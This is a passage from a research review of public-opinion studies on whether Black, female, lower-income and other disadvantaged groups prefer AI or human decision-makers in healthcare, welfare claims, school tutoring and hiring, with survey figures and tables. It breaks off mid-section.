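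Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Bigman and colleagues told respondents that Black people were dying at a much higher rate and that white doctors were under-diagnosing them, whereas Robertson and colleagues mentioned "racial and ethnic stereotypes" without saying whom the stereotypes harmed. Bias may also seem more dangerous when ventilators are scarce than in a sleep clinic, because a biased doctor can give one patient's ventilator to another. Respondents may also not have believed the promise that the AI was unbiased. In Koch-Bayram and colleagues' British interview experiment, an employer's assurance about preventing bias also had little effect.

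Black respondents had lower odds of choosing AI than white respondents (an odds ratio of 0.73) after adjusting for how much people trusted their doctor, hospitals and AI companies. If 47% of a group of white respondents chose AI, about 39% of comparable Black respondents would. Before the adjustment for trust, the odds ratio was 0.84, and the gap between the groups could be due to chance.

Adjusting for trust widens the gap partly because more Black respondents (57%) than white respondents (49%) trusted AI companies, and people who trusted those companies were more likely to choose AI. Black respondents chose AI less often than white respondents with the same level of trust, but the evidence of a gap is weak without that adjustment. Native Americans chose AI more often than white respondents (1.37). Robertson and colleagues call this a puzzle and warn that their Native American sample was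 small and unusually old and conservative.

### Preferring doctors while thinking them biased

Many Americans think doctors are more biased than AI but still want doctors to make the decisions. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Rojahn, Palu and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 203 people in March 2021. About 93% wanted a human medical professional, not an algorithm, to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and 88% wanted a human to decide when a patient should leave hospital. Yet the published test statistic implies that about 70% thought the human was more likely to make "culturally biased" decisions, so at least 63% must have held both views about emergency care.

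This can be rational. As in hiring, people may accept that a human is more biased and still want a human to decide. They may also think the doctor is more competent, or not expect the bias to harm them. For example, a white respondent can believe that doctors treat Black patients worse and still expect to be treated well. The survey did not compare racial groups, so it can't show whether people with more reason to fear the bias make the same choice.

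Pew's December 2022 survey, described earlier for its questions on hiring, allows that comparison for opinions about bias but not for choices. *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023) reports that 64% of Black adults called racial bias a major problem in health and medicine. Among Black adults who saw a problem of any size, 40% thought AI would reduce it and 25% thought AI would make it worse, according to IT-Online. White adults who saw a problem were more hopeful, with 54% expecting AI to reduce it and 12% expecting AI to make it worse.

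These Black adults were less hopeful about AI in medicine than about AI in hiring, where 47% expected improvement. In a 2020 survey, before ChatGPT's release, 40% of Black Americans and 30% of white Americans were concerned that AI would worsen discrimination based on people's health risks (described in Beets, Newman and colleagues, 2023, *Surveying Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*).

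A newer Pew survey of 3,488 adults, conducted in June 2026, measured how many people would be comfortable with their own doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments (Pasquini, 2026, *Appendix*).

| Group | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| White | 31% | 59% |
| Black | 30% | 57% |
| Hispanic | 24% | 64% |
| Asian (English speakers) | 39% | 54% |
| Men | 36% | 54% |
| Women | 24% | 65% |

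Most people in every group are uncomfortable with AI in healthcare, and Black and white adults give almost the same answers. But Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that the share who think AI will make patients' health worse has risen since 2022 by 12 points among Black adults and 11 points among Hispanic adults. It has hardly changed among the public as a whole.

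Some of the change in attitudes that looks racial could be partisan, because many Black Americans are Democrats. *Trends in Perception of Generative AI in Healthcare by US Adult Demographics* (2026) found that Republicans became more favourable to generative AI in healthcare between 2023 and 2025, while Democrats became less favourable.

Views of AI in health care differ more by income than by race. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 55% of upper-income adults expected AI to improve patients' health and 26% expected it to make their health worse. Among lower-income adults, who get worse care on average, 25% expected improvement and 41% expected harm. Lower-income adults were also less open to AI in all eight tasks in the survey, including routine ones such as ordering prescription refills. The survey did not ask people to compare AI with doctors, so it does not show that lower-income adults would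 choose a doctor over AI because they trust doctors.

In the same Pew Research Center survey, 84% of white adults wanted to be told if AI explained their lab results, compared with 65% of Black adults. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) also reports that 60% of white adults felt they had little or no say over AI in their care, compared with 43% of Black adults. Black patients may be less worried about AI, or some may not ask to be told because they doubt it would change how anyone treats them. The survey can't separate these two attitudes.

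### Distrust of doctors and distrust of the health system

A patient who distrusts doctors may welcome a tool that bypasses them, but one who distrusts the hospital has less reason to, because the hospital chooses the tool, supplies it with medical records and acts on the results.

Patients can distrust doctors both because of how they were treated themselves and because of how others of their race are treated. *Racial and ethnic differences in social determinants of health* (2025), a study of people with liver cancer that did not involve AI, found that 12% of Black patients said doctors had treated them badly because of their race, compared with 3.5% of white patients. Larger shares of Black patients reported distrust about how doctors treat people of their race in general. For example, 23% said that doctors hide information from people of their race, compared with 5.5% of white patients.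 Many Black patients may therefore distrust medicine because of what they know has happened to others, even if no doctor has treated them badly.

Discrimination in care seems to reduce trust in a health system's AI. Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,039 Americans, about a third of whom trusted their health system to use AI responsibly. People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care had lower odds of trusting their health system to do so (odds ratio 0.66) and of believing that it would protect them from harm by an AI tool (0.57). If 34% of people without such experiences trusted their health system to use AI responsibly, the first ratio would imply that about 25% of otherwise similar people who had experienced discrimination did.

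The job-interview experiments found no such distrust of the algorithm, but Nong and Platt asked about a health system's use of AI without comparing AI with a doctor. Someone who reports little trust in the system's use of AI might distrust its doctors even more.

Ignorance of AI doesn't clearly explain the distrust. Nong and Platt found no link between trust and either AI knowledge or health literacy. For *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use*, Rinderknecht, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 230 adults from these groups. Familiarity with AI was high, and about three-quarters of respondents understood how it could be used in healthcare.

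Robertson and colleagues' data allow a more direct check on whether distrust of doctors drives people to AI, and they show little sign that it does. Respondents who trusted their own doctor less chose the AI clinic only slightly more often, and the difference could be chance. Trust in AI companies mattered much more, with each extra point on an 11-point scale raising the odds of choosing AI by 29%. Distrusting a doctor is apparently not enough to make patients choose AI, because they also need a reason to trust it.

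A doctor's involvement may also reassure some groups more than others. Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues (2026), in *Physician versus patient use of AI for diabetes prevention*, surveyed 1,939 Americans in April and May 2025. Respondents imagined being at risk of diabetes and rated their comfort with two uses of AI. In one, an AI tool drafted a treatment plan from their medical records, which their doctor revised before discussing it with them. In the other, their doctor told them about a chatbot that could read their glucose data and health records and advise them on diet and exercise.

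Overall, people were somewhat more comfortable with the doctor's tool than with the chatbot (2.49 against 2.27 on a 4-point scale). The odds of being comfortable with the doctor's tool were about half as high for Black respondents as for white respondents (odds ratio 0.51), but the two groups did not differ significantly in their comfort with the chatbot.

According to a rough calculation from the published figures, about 53% of white respondents were comfortable with the doctor's tool and about 38% with the chatbot, while about 40% of Black respondents were comfortable with each. The doctor's review seems to have made AI more acceptable to white respondents but made little difference to Black respondents. This resembles the court experiments, in which keeping a human in charge did less to reassure Black participants.

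It might also explain why Pew found no gap between Black and white adults in 2026. Pew asked about a doctor "using AI" without saying that the doctor would check the results, so white respondents had less reason to feel reassured. But the surveys also differed in date and wording, and Carmona Clavijo and colleagues showed their respondents a short video about AI first.

Using a language model can damage a doctor's standing with patients in general. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025) reports a June 2024 experiment in which 1,762 Americans saw a profile of a doctor. Their intention to seek help from the doctor, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.50 when the profile did not mention AI, 0.34 when the doctor made moderate use of AI "such as ChatGPT", and 0.30 when the doctor used it extensively. The effect was similar across age, sex, education and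 political party. About 83% of the participants were white, so the experiment provides little evidence about patients who distrust doctors because of race.

### When the patient picks the AI

People can now consult a chatbot without going through a hospital. If some patients are reluctant to use medical AI because they distrust institutions, they might be more willing to use a tool they have chosen themselves.

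Some patterns of use fit this idea. *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a 2026 brief from the health policy organisation KFF, reports that about one in three US adults use AI for health advice, and that Black and Hispanic adults are more likely than others to use it for mental health advice. Patients might especially fear a doctor's judgment when discussing mental health.

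Cost and convenience are at least equally plausible explanations, though. According to PBS, younger and lower-income people have used AI to fill gaps in their care. Someone who can't afford an appointment, or can't take time off work for one, is choosing between a chatbot and nothing. This could also explain why lower-income people use AI for health advice even though they are more pessimistic than others about its effect on healthcare.

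The chatbot in Carmona Clavijo and colleagues' survey is only a partial test of avoiding the doctor, because the doctor suggested it and it had access to the patient's records. Women were less comfortable with it than men (odds ratio 0.71), but sex made no significant difference to comfort with the doctor's tool once the researchers accounted for other characteristics. Women also have reasons to worry about how doctors treat them, so avoiding the doctor evidently isn't enough to make a chatbot attractive.

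People from ethnic minorities may also distrust the chatbot itself. In *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a 2025 project to design a health chatbot with people from ethnic minorities, participants stressed the need to train it on diverse and unbiased data. The researchers concluded that these users may need clear assurances that a chatbot will not discriminate. They also suggested that good experiences with a chatbot could build trust among people who fear discrimination from doctors and lead them to use health services more.

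That last possibility matters because a chatbot mostly gives advice and isn't a decision-maker in the way a hospital's triage algorithm is. It can't order a scan or admit a patient, so someone who consults one to avoid a biased doctor may still need that doctor to act on its advice.

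## Welfare claimants and lower-income parents

Two research teams, one studying welfare benefits and the other school tutoring, found that economically disadvantaged people leaned further towards human judgment over AI than other people did. The difference was small for benefits but large for some of the tutoring choices. In Pew's 2026 survey, lower-income Americans were also more pessimistic than others about AI in health care, but Pew did not ask whether they would rather have a human decide.

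### Trading accuracy for speed

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three online experiments with 3,249 people in the US and UK. In the first two, participants imagined that either a public servant or an "AI program" could decide an application for benefits. The researchers did not explain how the program worked. The program was usually faster than the public servant but usually rejected more people who were entitled to the money.

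In the US experiment, a public servant took eight weeks to decide on an application. Participants rated 36 versions of the AI program on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The versions saved one to six weeks and made 5% to 30% more wrongful rejections. In one version, applicants would get a decision after seven weeks instead of eight, but with 5% more wrongful rejections. The UK experiment used Universal Credit, a benefit for low-income households, and a normal wait of four weeks. Its 20 versions saved up to three weeks and made up to 20% more wrongful rejections.

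| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| People answering for themselves | 506 | 739 |
| Share of them claiming benefits | 21% | 47% |
| Extra wrongful rejections that cancelled out a week saved | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Claimants' average rating of the AI, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Range of that gap across versions | 0.3 to 12.8 points | 0.1 to 8.7 points |

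Relative to the total wait, British and American participants made almost the same trade-off. The British seem to have valued a week's shorter wait twice as much as the Americans did, but a week was a quarter of the British wait and only an eighth of the American one.

When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servant, British participants still slightly preferred the human, with an average score of 45.4 on the preference scale. An AI that saved a week but raised wrongful rejections by 5 points would have scored about the same.

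In both experiments, the AI was faster than the public servant but no more accurate, and neither experiment described the public servant as biased. The results therefore show how claimants feel about such an AI, but not whether they would choose AI to avoid a prejudiced official.

### How far claimants and non-claimants differ

The gap of almost six points is small compared with how much individual answers varied. When the AI and the public servant performed equally well, the standard deviation of the British ratings (roughly, how far a typical answer was from the average) was 28.7 points, about five times the gap. If ratings in both groups followed a bell curve with that spread, a randomly chosen claimant would be less willing to use the AI than a randomly chosen non-claimant about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

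Dong and colleagues also looked for distinct types of respondent without using claimant status to define them. They had predicted they would find such types, but no grouping fitted the data clearly better than the others. Many claimants were evidently more open to AI than the average non-claimant.

Claimants gave the AI lower average ratings in every version, but each participant rated all the versions, so a general dislike of AI would lower every rating. The stronger evidence is that the gap was nearly the same size in two countries and statistically significant in both. The replication matters because the US experiment was exploratory, as the researchers noted in an earlier version of the paper, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024).

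The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) found a similarly modest difference by income in a UK survey of 3,513 people from November 2024. Among people on low incomes, 68% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, compared with 63% of respondents overall. People on low incomes were also more likely to think that the drawbacks of particular uses of AI outweighed the benefits, even after controlling for age, gender, education, digital skills and awareness of each use.

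### Predicting what the other group wants

In the first two experiments, Dong and colleagues randomly assigned the remaining participants to answer as they thought the other group would, with claimants answering as non-claimants and vice versa. British participants earned an extra three pence for each answer within five points of the other group's average, up to 60 pence in total. The US experiment offered no such reward.

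Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let the AI decide by 6.4 points in the US and, despite the payments, by 4.2 points in the UK. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points in the US. In the UK, their estimates were only 0.9 points too low, a gap that could be due to chance.

Subtracting these errors from the actual gaps gives the gap that each group imagined.

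| How much more willing non-claimants were than claimants | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Actual gap | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Gap that non-claimants imagined | −0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Gap that claimants imagined | 1.1 points | 4.8 points |

American non-claimants in effect assumed that claimants felt the same way as they did, an error psychologists call false consensus. American claimants made almost the same mistake, and a rough calculation suggests that the difference between the two groups' errors could easily be due to chance. The evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them therefore comes mainly from the UK, where the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had also registered a prediction before the UK experiment that non-claimants would be poor at predicting claimants' preferences.

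The researchers found no credible evidence that British non-claimants predicted claimants' preferences better if they had claimed other benefits, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon. An agency that asks the general public what claimants would accept may therefore slightly overestimate claimants' acceptance of AI.

### The promise of an appeal

Some participants in the UK experiment also read that applicants could appeal to a public servant if the AI rejected them. They believed this, but it did not significantly change their choices between the AI and the public servant. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a summary from the lead researcher's institution, the Max Planck Society, says the promise of an appeal slightly increased trust in the AI but did not change claimants' basic reluctance.

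By contrast, 65% of respondents to the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey said that procedures for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI. Both findings can be true, because someone may prefer an AI with an appeal to one without, yet still prefer a public servant to either. An appeal also takes time, and a claimant who has no money for rent may not be able to wait.

An AI that decides claims by itself is still hypothetical in the UK. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Universal Credit, does not use AI to replace human judgment in determining or denying payments, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025). In October 2026 the department said it also does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). But it is testing an AI model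 that selects Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Claimants might judge this kind of system differently from one that decides claims, because it exposes them to the risk of a mistake without offering faster payment.

### Choosing between two AI programs

In December 2024, Dong and colleagues ran a third experiment, a conjoint study in which 800 Americans, half of them claimants, each made 30 choices between two AI programs. Participants read that public servants took 40 working days and wrongly rejected 30% of applications, but they could not choose a public servant. The experiment therefore shows how much weight people gave to speed and accuracy, but not whether claimants prefer humans.

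The table covers the 402 people who answered for themselves. It compares each change with a program that performed as well as the public servants.

| Change in the AI program | Effect on claimants' choices | Effect on non-claimants' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Wait falls from 40 to 20 working days | +11 points | +19 points |
| Wrongful rejections rise from 30% to 45% | −58 points | −64 points |

Claimants and non-claimants both cared far more about wrongful rejections than about speed. But across all the levels tested, claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and wrongful rejections about 9% less. This is surprising, because people who depend on benefits would seem to be the most affected by slow payments and mistakes. Claimants may have doubted that the AI would be faster. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants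 fail to recognise.

The two groups' predictions about each other were also less one-sided. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about speed (by 8.2 points) and wrongful rejections (by 4.9 points). Claimants made no significant error about speed, but they underestimated non-claimants' concern about wrongful rejections by 8 points.

### Parents and scarce tutors

For the school survey mentioned in the first section, Johnson and Zhang questioned 4,378 current and former parents from a nationally representative US panel in November 2021. The parents read about a school district that could afford tutors for only 15% of the students who had fallen behind during the pandemic.

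The researchers randomly varied which of four methods the district already used to choose students. School counsellors used their judgment, parents requested a tutor, staff applied fixed cutoffs for test scores and family income, or a lottery gave needier students better odds. The district was considering switching to a predictive model, trained on ten years of student records to identify who was likely to fail ninth grade. All the methods used academic results and family finances, so they differed mainly in how they weighed them.

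Most parents thought the algorithm was fairer than each method it would replace. The share was 81% when the alternative was the lottery, 61% when it was the fixed cutoffs, and only about 55% when it was counsellors' judgment or parents' requests.

Parents' views on those last two comparisons differed widely by education. Among parents with a college degree, 70% thought the algorithm was fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40% of parents with a high school education or less. When the algorithm was compared with counsellors' judgment, the figures were 64% and 48%. So most of the less educated parents thought the methods based on personal knowledge were fairer. Johnson and Zhang found a similar pattern by income, but little disagreement about the lottery.

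Liberals were also more likely than conservatives to consider parents' requests less fair than the algorithm (62% versus 32%). There was no such political divide over counsellors, so political views are unlikely to explain why less educated parents trusted counsellors more.

Johnson and Zhang had expected the opposite result for lower-income and less educated parents. Schools tend to respond more to affluent parents, who press more effectively for what they want, so poorer parents had reason to welcome an algorithm that ignores such pressure. They had also predicted differences by race, but found no consistent ones. In this survey, belonging to a group that schools often treat worse was not enough to make parents prefer the algorithm.

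Parents' written explanations help show why. The researchers classified 422 of them by hand and used a language model for the rest. Nearly all parents who mentioned targeting wanted tutors to go to the students who needed them most, but they disagreed about whether the algorithm or a counsellor could identify those students. Opponents of the algorithm thought it would miss important facts. One wrote, "The predictive model doesn't SEE what's going on. A person does." Supporters worried that a counsellor's feelings could distort the choice, or that the neediest students might not have parents who would ask for help.

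Parents who were lower-income, less educated, conservative, Black or Hispanic were more likely to see an algorithm's impersonal knowledge as a drawback. However, parents' views on which method was fairer did not differ consistently by race.

### How parents reacted to bias in the algorithm

After giving their first opinion, parents read that the district had used the algorithm for a year and found a problem. The algorithm lacked previous-school records for students who moved often, so it wrongly rated them as having little need and never recommended them for a tutor. Many of these students came from lower-income families.

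Before this update, 63% of parents rated the algorithm as fairer. Afterwards, 43% said the district should use it. Some of the drop may be because the two questions differed, since a parent can consider a method fair without recommending it. Among parents who had first rated the algorithm as fairer, 37% now recommended against it.

| Parents who first rated the algorithm as fairer | Share who then opposed using it |
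|---|---|
| High school or less | 44% |
| College degree | 34% |
| Income under $30,000 | 44% |
| Income over $100,000 | 36% |

Opposition was strongest among the parents closest to the families the algorithm would harm, but the differences were only 8 to 10 percentage points. Even in those groups, most of the algorithm's initial supporters still wanted the district to use it. Black and Hispanic parents were 4 and 5 points more likely than white parents to turn against it, but chance could explain both differences. Liberals and conservatives reacted similarly.

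Johnson and Zhang take this as a sign that people object more when a bias harms people like themselves. That is plausible, but less educated parents also favoured personal judgment more from the start, so those who chose the algorithm may have been less committed to it and so easier to put off. The update also didn't mention any failings in the method the algorithm had replaced. If parents had also read that counsellors overlooked poor students, fewer might have changed their minds.

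### Why economic disadvantage might favour human judgment

Most of the evidence that women or Black Americans move towards AI comes from studies that changed the human evaluator or reminded people of inequality. The studies of claimants and parents instead measured differences between groups, and neither varied how the human decision-maker felt about poor people. Together, these results therefore don't show that poverty pushes people towards human decision-makers while sexism and racism push them towards AI. A claimant who generally prefers a public servant might still switch to AI if she expected the public servant to be hostile. In Bigman and colleagues' hospital experiment in Singapore, students who rated their own social standing lower did move towards the algorithm after reading about inequality.

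There may still be a real difference, because AI has less to offer someone who fears discrimination for being poor. A hiring algorithm can ignore an applicant's sex, and a traffic camera can ignore a driver's race. Replacing a benefits official with AI may spare claimants a contemptuous interviewer, but the system still has to examine their income to determine eligibility.

The harm done by a wrongful refusal is another possible reason. Losing a benefit can leave a household without money for rent or food, whereas participants in the hiring experiments had little or nothing at stake. But Dong and colleagues' results do not fit this explanation well. In the third experiment, claimants were no more sensitive than non-claimants to additional mistakes. In the US experiment, the gap between the groups was widest when the AI made few extra mistakes and saved little time. If fear of mistakes were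 the main cause, the gap should have grown as mistakes became more common, although it may have been unable to grow if both groups were already giving the least accurate versions very low ratings. In the UK, claimants' average rating was lower than non-claimants' even for the version that made no extra mistakes.

Claimants may also have had bad experiences with automated systems. Amnesty International reports that the DWP's use of technology has caused immense stress to people who are disabled, seriously ill, poor or not confident online. Until early 2024, the department automatically suspended payments that its fraud detector flagged. The Big Issue reports that an official told MPs the department had changed this approach partly because of feedback from claimants. In the earlier sum, such experiences would raise dA, the loss a person expects from the AI's bias, or lower sA, their expected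 chance of a good outcome from it.

However, not all experience of digital services is bad. In surveys of about 10,000 people each in 2024 and 2025, DWP found that customers who had used its online services were more likely than others to say that DWP clearly explained the reasons for its decisions. But using an online service is different from having AI make a decision, and people who struggle with computers may avoid these services. Experience is also unlikely to explain the parents' views, since they were judging a hypothetical district's algorithm and few are likely to have knowingly dealt with a similar one.

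The need to explain unusual circumstances fits both groups better. A claimant may have irregular hours, an illness that comes and goes, or a child who lives with them for part of the week. A struggling student may have problems at home that do not appear in school records. Discretion can let an official take such facts into account, though it can also let in prejudice. Someone who expects the benefit to outweigh the prejudice has a reason to prefer a human. In the sum, the official's ability to consider these facts raises sH, the chance of a good outcome from a human before any loss to discrimination.

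The parents' comments support this explanation directly, but the support for claimants is indirect because Dong and colleagues did not ask them for their reasons. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 60% of the public worried that AI would not account for individual differences when assessing eligibility for benefits. Among Black respondents, 71% were concerned about this use of AI, compared with 59% of the public, which suggests that race doesn't consistently lead people to favour AI for benefits decisions.

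Language models could weaken this reason for preferring humans, because an applicant can describe a complicated situation to them in ordinary words. So far the public seems doubtful. *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), a poll for AdviceUK, which represents advice services, found that 35% of UK adults had used an AI tool for help with a problem such as money, benefits or housing, but 81% agreed that AI cannot replace a human adviser when a problem is complex or sensitive. The poll concerned advice to the general public, and neither Dong and colleagues nor Johnson and Zhang tested a decision-maker to which people could explain their situation.

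## Which explanations fit the results

No single explanation fits all the results so far. The best-supported one is that people favour AI more when they expect a particular human to treat them badly, and this seems to apply to people in general, not only disadvantaged groups. People also tend to think that algorithms are less biased than humans, but that belief alone often isn't enough to make them choose an algorithm. Welfare claimants and less educated parents may lean towards humans because they want someone to take their circumstances into account.

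### Expecting AI to be impartial

One explanation is that people choose AI because they expect it to treat everyone alike. The seven studies in *Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination* (Jago and Laurin, 2022) fit this explanation. Participants tended to assume that algorithms discriminate less than humans because they saw them as more accurate and less emotional. They were also more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them when they thought someone might discriminate against them. Jago and Laurin warn that this trust may be misplaced, because algorithms can make discrimination systematic and hide it.

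However, people can think AI is impartial without wanting it to decide, as Claudy, Aquino and Graso found in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed* (2022). In their first experiment, 118 people imagined applying to two companies, one where a human resources manager made the decision and one where an AI program did. On a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is more impartial), the average answer was 4.2. But 77% chose the manager, and on average participants thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job. Of those who chose the AI, 93% did so because they thought it would be less biased.

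Impartiality may therefore appeal mainly to people who expect to lose from favouritism. In Claudy and colleagues' second experiment, 369 people chose whether a human or an AI program should make decisions about hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. They read that the human preferred people with certain characteristics, such as a particular race, sex or age, and that the program ignored these characteristics.

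| The human's bias | Share choosing the AI |
|---|---|
| In the participant's favour | 37% |
| In an unknown direction | 63% |
| Against the participant | 81% |

More than a third of participants turned down a human who would have favoured them, so some people may value fair treatment for its own sake. But most chose the human.

In a third experiment, which relied more on participants' imagination, Claudy and colleagues asked 318 people to imagine being a retail manager applying for a new job. Some imagined that people in their industry respected them, and others that people looked down on them. Participants then chose either the store's current manager or an AI to interview them and make the hiring decision. Of those who imagined being respected, 19% chose the AI, compared with 41% of those who imagined being looked down on.

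Claudy and colleagues conclude that the usual preference for humans reverses when people are thinking about human bias. That is true of the second experiment, but in the third most people still chose the human. This may be because participants in the second experiment knew that the human was biased and that the AI was not, while those in the third had to guess, as real applicants do. In the third experiment, participants whom others looked down on expected more bias, but they also felt less qualified than their rivals, so some may have chosen the AI because they expected to interview badly.

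*Ruled by robots*, the experiment in which a majority preferred an algorithm to a human for redistributing money, provides the main evidence against this explanation. Participants earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle. The researchers then paired them up, and each chose whether a human or an algorithm should divide the pair's combined earnings. To create a possible source of bias, the researchers had asked everyone beforehand whether they preferred a painting by Klee or one by Kandinsky. In one version, the human decision-maker and both participants knew these choices.

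| What participants knew | Share choosing the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Nobody's painting choice | 63.3% |
| The human shared only their own taste | 63.4% |
| The human shared only the other participant's taste | 64.6% |

The possibility of bias made almost no difference, so a majority can prefer an algorithm for other reasons. One may be that the algorithm applied the views of several hundred survey respondents on fairness, while the human was a single stranger. But the experiment is a weak test of what people do when they expect discrimination. Few participants can have expected to lose much because of their taste in paintings, especially since the human gained nothing by favouring anyone and had been told to be fair.

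The results from disadvantaged groups give this explanation only partial support. In Pethig and Kroenung's experiment on internal job applications, women rated the algorithm as more objective than a male manager, but these ratings were only weakly linked to their preferences. Compared with other participants, people who had faced discrimination did not see the algorithm as any less biased relative to a human. Less educated parents preferred school counsellors to an algorithm, even though schools tend to respond more to affluent families.

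### Learning that AI can be biased

If people choose AI because they think it is impartial, learning that algorithms can copy human bias should make them less likely to choose it. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 716 Americans. All of them read that an investigation had found that a company's algorithm for scoring job applicants gave Black applicants lower scores than similarly qualified white applicants. Some also read that the algorithm had learned from past human decisions, and others read both this and a warning that it would repeat any biases in those decisions.

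These explanations made participants more likely to believe that algorithms perpetuate bias, but had no significant effect on how fair or trustworthy they thought the algorithm was. The explicit warning did lower trust among white participants, whom the algorithm favoured, by about 0.7 points relative to other participants on a 7-point scale.

Everyone already knew that this algorithm discriminated, so knowing why may have added little. An explanation might have more effect on people who assume an algorithm is fair because nobody has told them otherwise. Still, the result fits Stoeckel's suggestion, reported by the University of Exeter, that people judge AI by general assumptions about computers.

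Some surveys suggest that Black Americans' assumptions about algorithms depend on the decision. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (Morse, Teodorescu and Bart, 2024) cites a 2018 survey by Smith about algorithms that use personal data. In that survey, 45% of Black respondents thought it was fair for such an algorithm to judge people's financial responsibility, compared with 25% of white respondents. But 61% of Black respondents thought it was unfair for one to judge eligibility for parole, compared with 49% of white respondents. A general belief that algorithms are impartial can't explain both results. Black respondents may have thought that an algorithm would inherit more bias from the justice system than from lenders, or that parole decisions require judging the whole person.

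In another study that Morse and colleagues cite, researchers asked Californians about a proposal to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. People of colour were more likely than white people to think this would worsen racial inequality in the justice system (76% versus 63%), but they found no significant link between demographic factors and support for the proposal. Someone can expect an algorithm to be biased and still think it is no worse than the existing system.

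### Distrusting a particular human

People might also prefer AI because they distrust the human who would otherwise decide, even if they don't think especially well of AI. If so, their preference should change depending on who that human is, among advantaged people as well as disadvantaged ones.

*Ad Machina* tested this using party politics. In the summer of 2024, researchers asked about 2,500 Americans whether they would support letting AI set the Federal Reserve's base interest rate. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, had been appointed by Donald Trump, a Republican, and reappointed by Joe Biden, a Democrat, so the researchers could truthfully link him to either party. Respondents supported AI more when they read that a president from the opposing party, rather than their own, had appointed Powell.

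The researchers estimate that coming to see Powell as a political opponent raised support for AI by more than 45%. That figure applies only to people whose view of Powell changed because of what they read, so the effect on respondents as a whole was smaller. It also doesn't show a majority wanted AI to set interest rates.

Republicans and Democrats are not disadvantaged groups in the sense used here, and an interest rate doesn't single out individuals. Yet the result follows the same pattern as the shifts among women facing a male evaluator and Black respondents shown white police officers. Claudy and colleagues found similar shifts after randomly assigning people to imagine that a human favoured or disfavoured them. Miller and colleagues found that automation made people more willing to apply to a government programme when the programme's goals conflicted with their politics. The basic reaction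 does not seem to depend on being disadvantaged.

Disadvantage could still matter by affecting how often people expect a human to be biased against them. Suppose two groups react as participants did in Claudy and colleagues' second experiment, where 81% chose AI when the human was biased against them and 37% did when the human was biased in their favour. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 80% of the humans one group faces are biased against it and 20% are biased in its favour, while the other group faces the reverse. The first group would then choose AI about 72% of the time and the second about 46%, although both react to bias in the same way.

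- The first group chooses AI in 0.8 × 81% + 0.2 × 37% = 72% of cases.
- The second group chooses AI in 0.2 × 81% + 0.8 × 37% = 46% of cases.

The groups differ by 26 points, even though any two people facing the same human would be equally likely to choose AI. This would also explain why, in Koch-Bayram and colleagues' experiments, having faced discrimination predicted people's reactions better than their sex or ethnicity did. People who had faced it differed from others mainly in how they viewed humans.

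A proper test of this account would give advantaged and disadvantaged people the same reason to expect bias and compare their reactions. Claudy and colleagues leave open the possibility that people who face prejudice because of their race, sex or sexual orientation would support AI more strongly. They might find a warning of bias more believable, for instance, or have more to lose.

Distrust of a particular human explains less in medicine. Robertson and colleagues found that people's trust in their own doctor had little effect on whether they chose an AI clinic, while their trust in AI companies had a large effect. Distrust of a particular human also can't explain why 43% of Miller and Keiser's Black respondents preferred a camera even to Black officers.

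### Blaming society for inequality

Another explanation is that people who blame inequality on external causes, such as discrimination or unequal schools, may have less faith in human judgment than those who think people get what they deserve. Wu (2025), in *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference*, tested this in seven experiments with 961 people in total. Attributing inequality to external causes increased participants' preference for algorithmic decisions in several settings, including healthcare and recruitment.

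This could explain why, in Bigman and colleagues' Singapore experiment, lower-status students' preferences shifted towards a hospital's algorithm after they read about an inequality with an external cause unrelated to prejudiced doctors. Expected bias does not explain that shift.

Blaming society for inequality may also help to explain some political differences. Liberals, who tend to put more weight on external causes of inequality, were more likely than conservatives to think an algorithm was fairer than letting parents request tutors. Democrats also preferred human judges to algorithms by a smaller margin than Republicans did. But liberal and conservative parents did not disagree in this way about counsellors, so blaming society does not seem to make people favour algorithms over every kind of human judgment.

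Lima and colleagues found that information about injustice can shift racial groups' ratings of a biased hiring algorithm in opposite directions. Before reading about the algorithm, about half of their participants read two paragraphs on how American employers have discriminated against Black applicants and favoured white ones. Everyone then rated the algorithm from −3 to 3. The averages below are calculated from the published regression coefficients.

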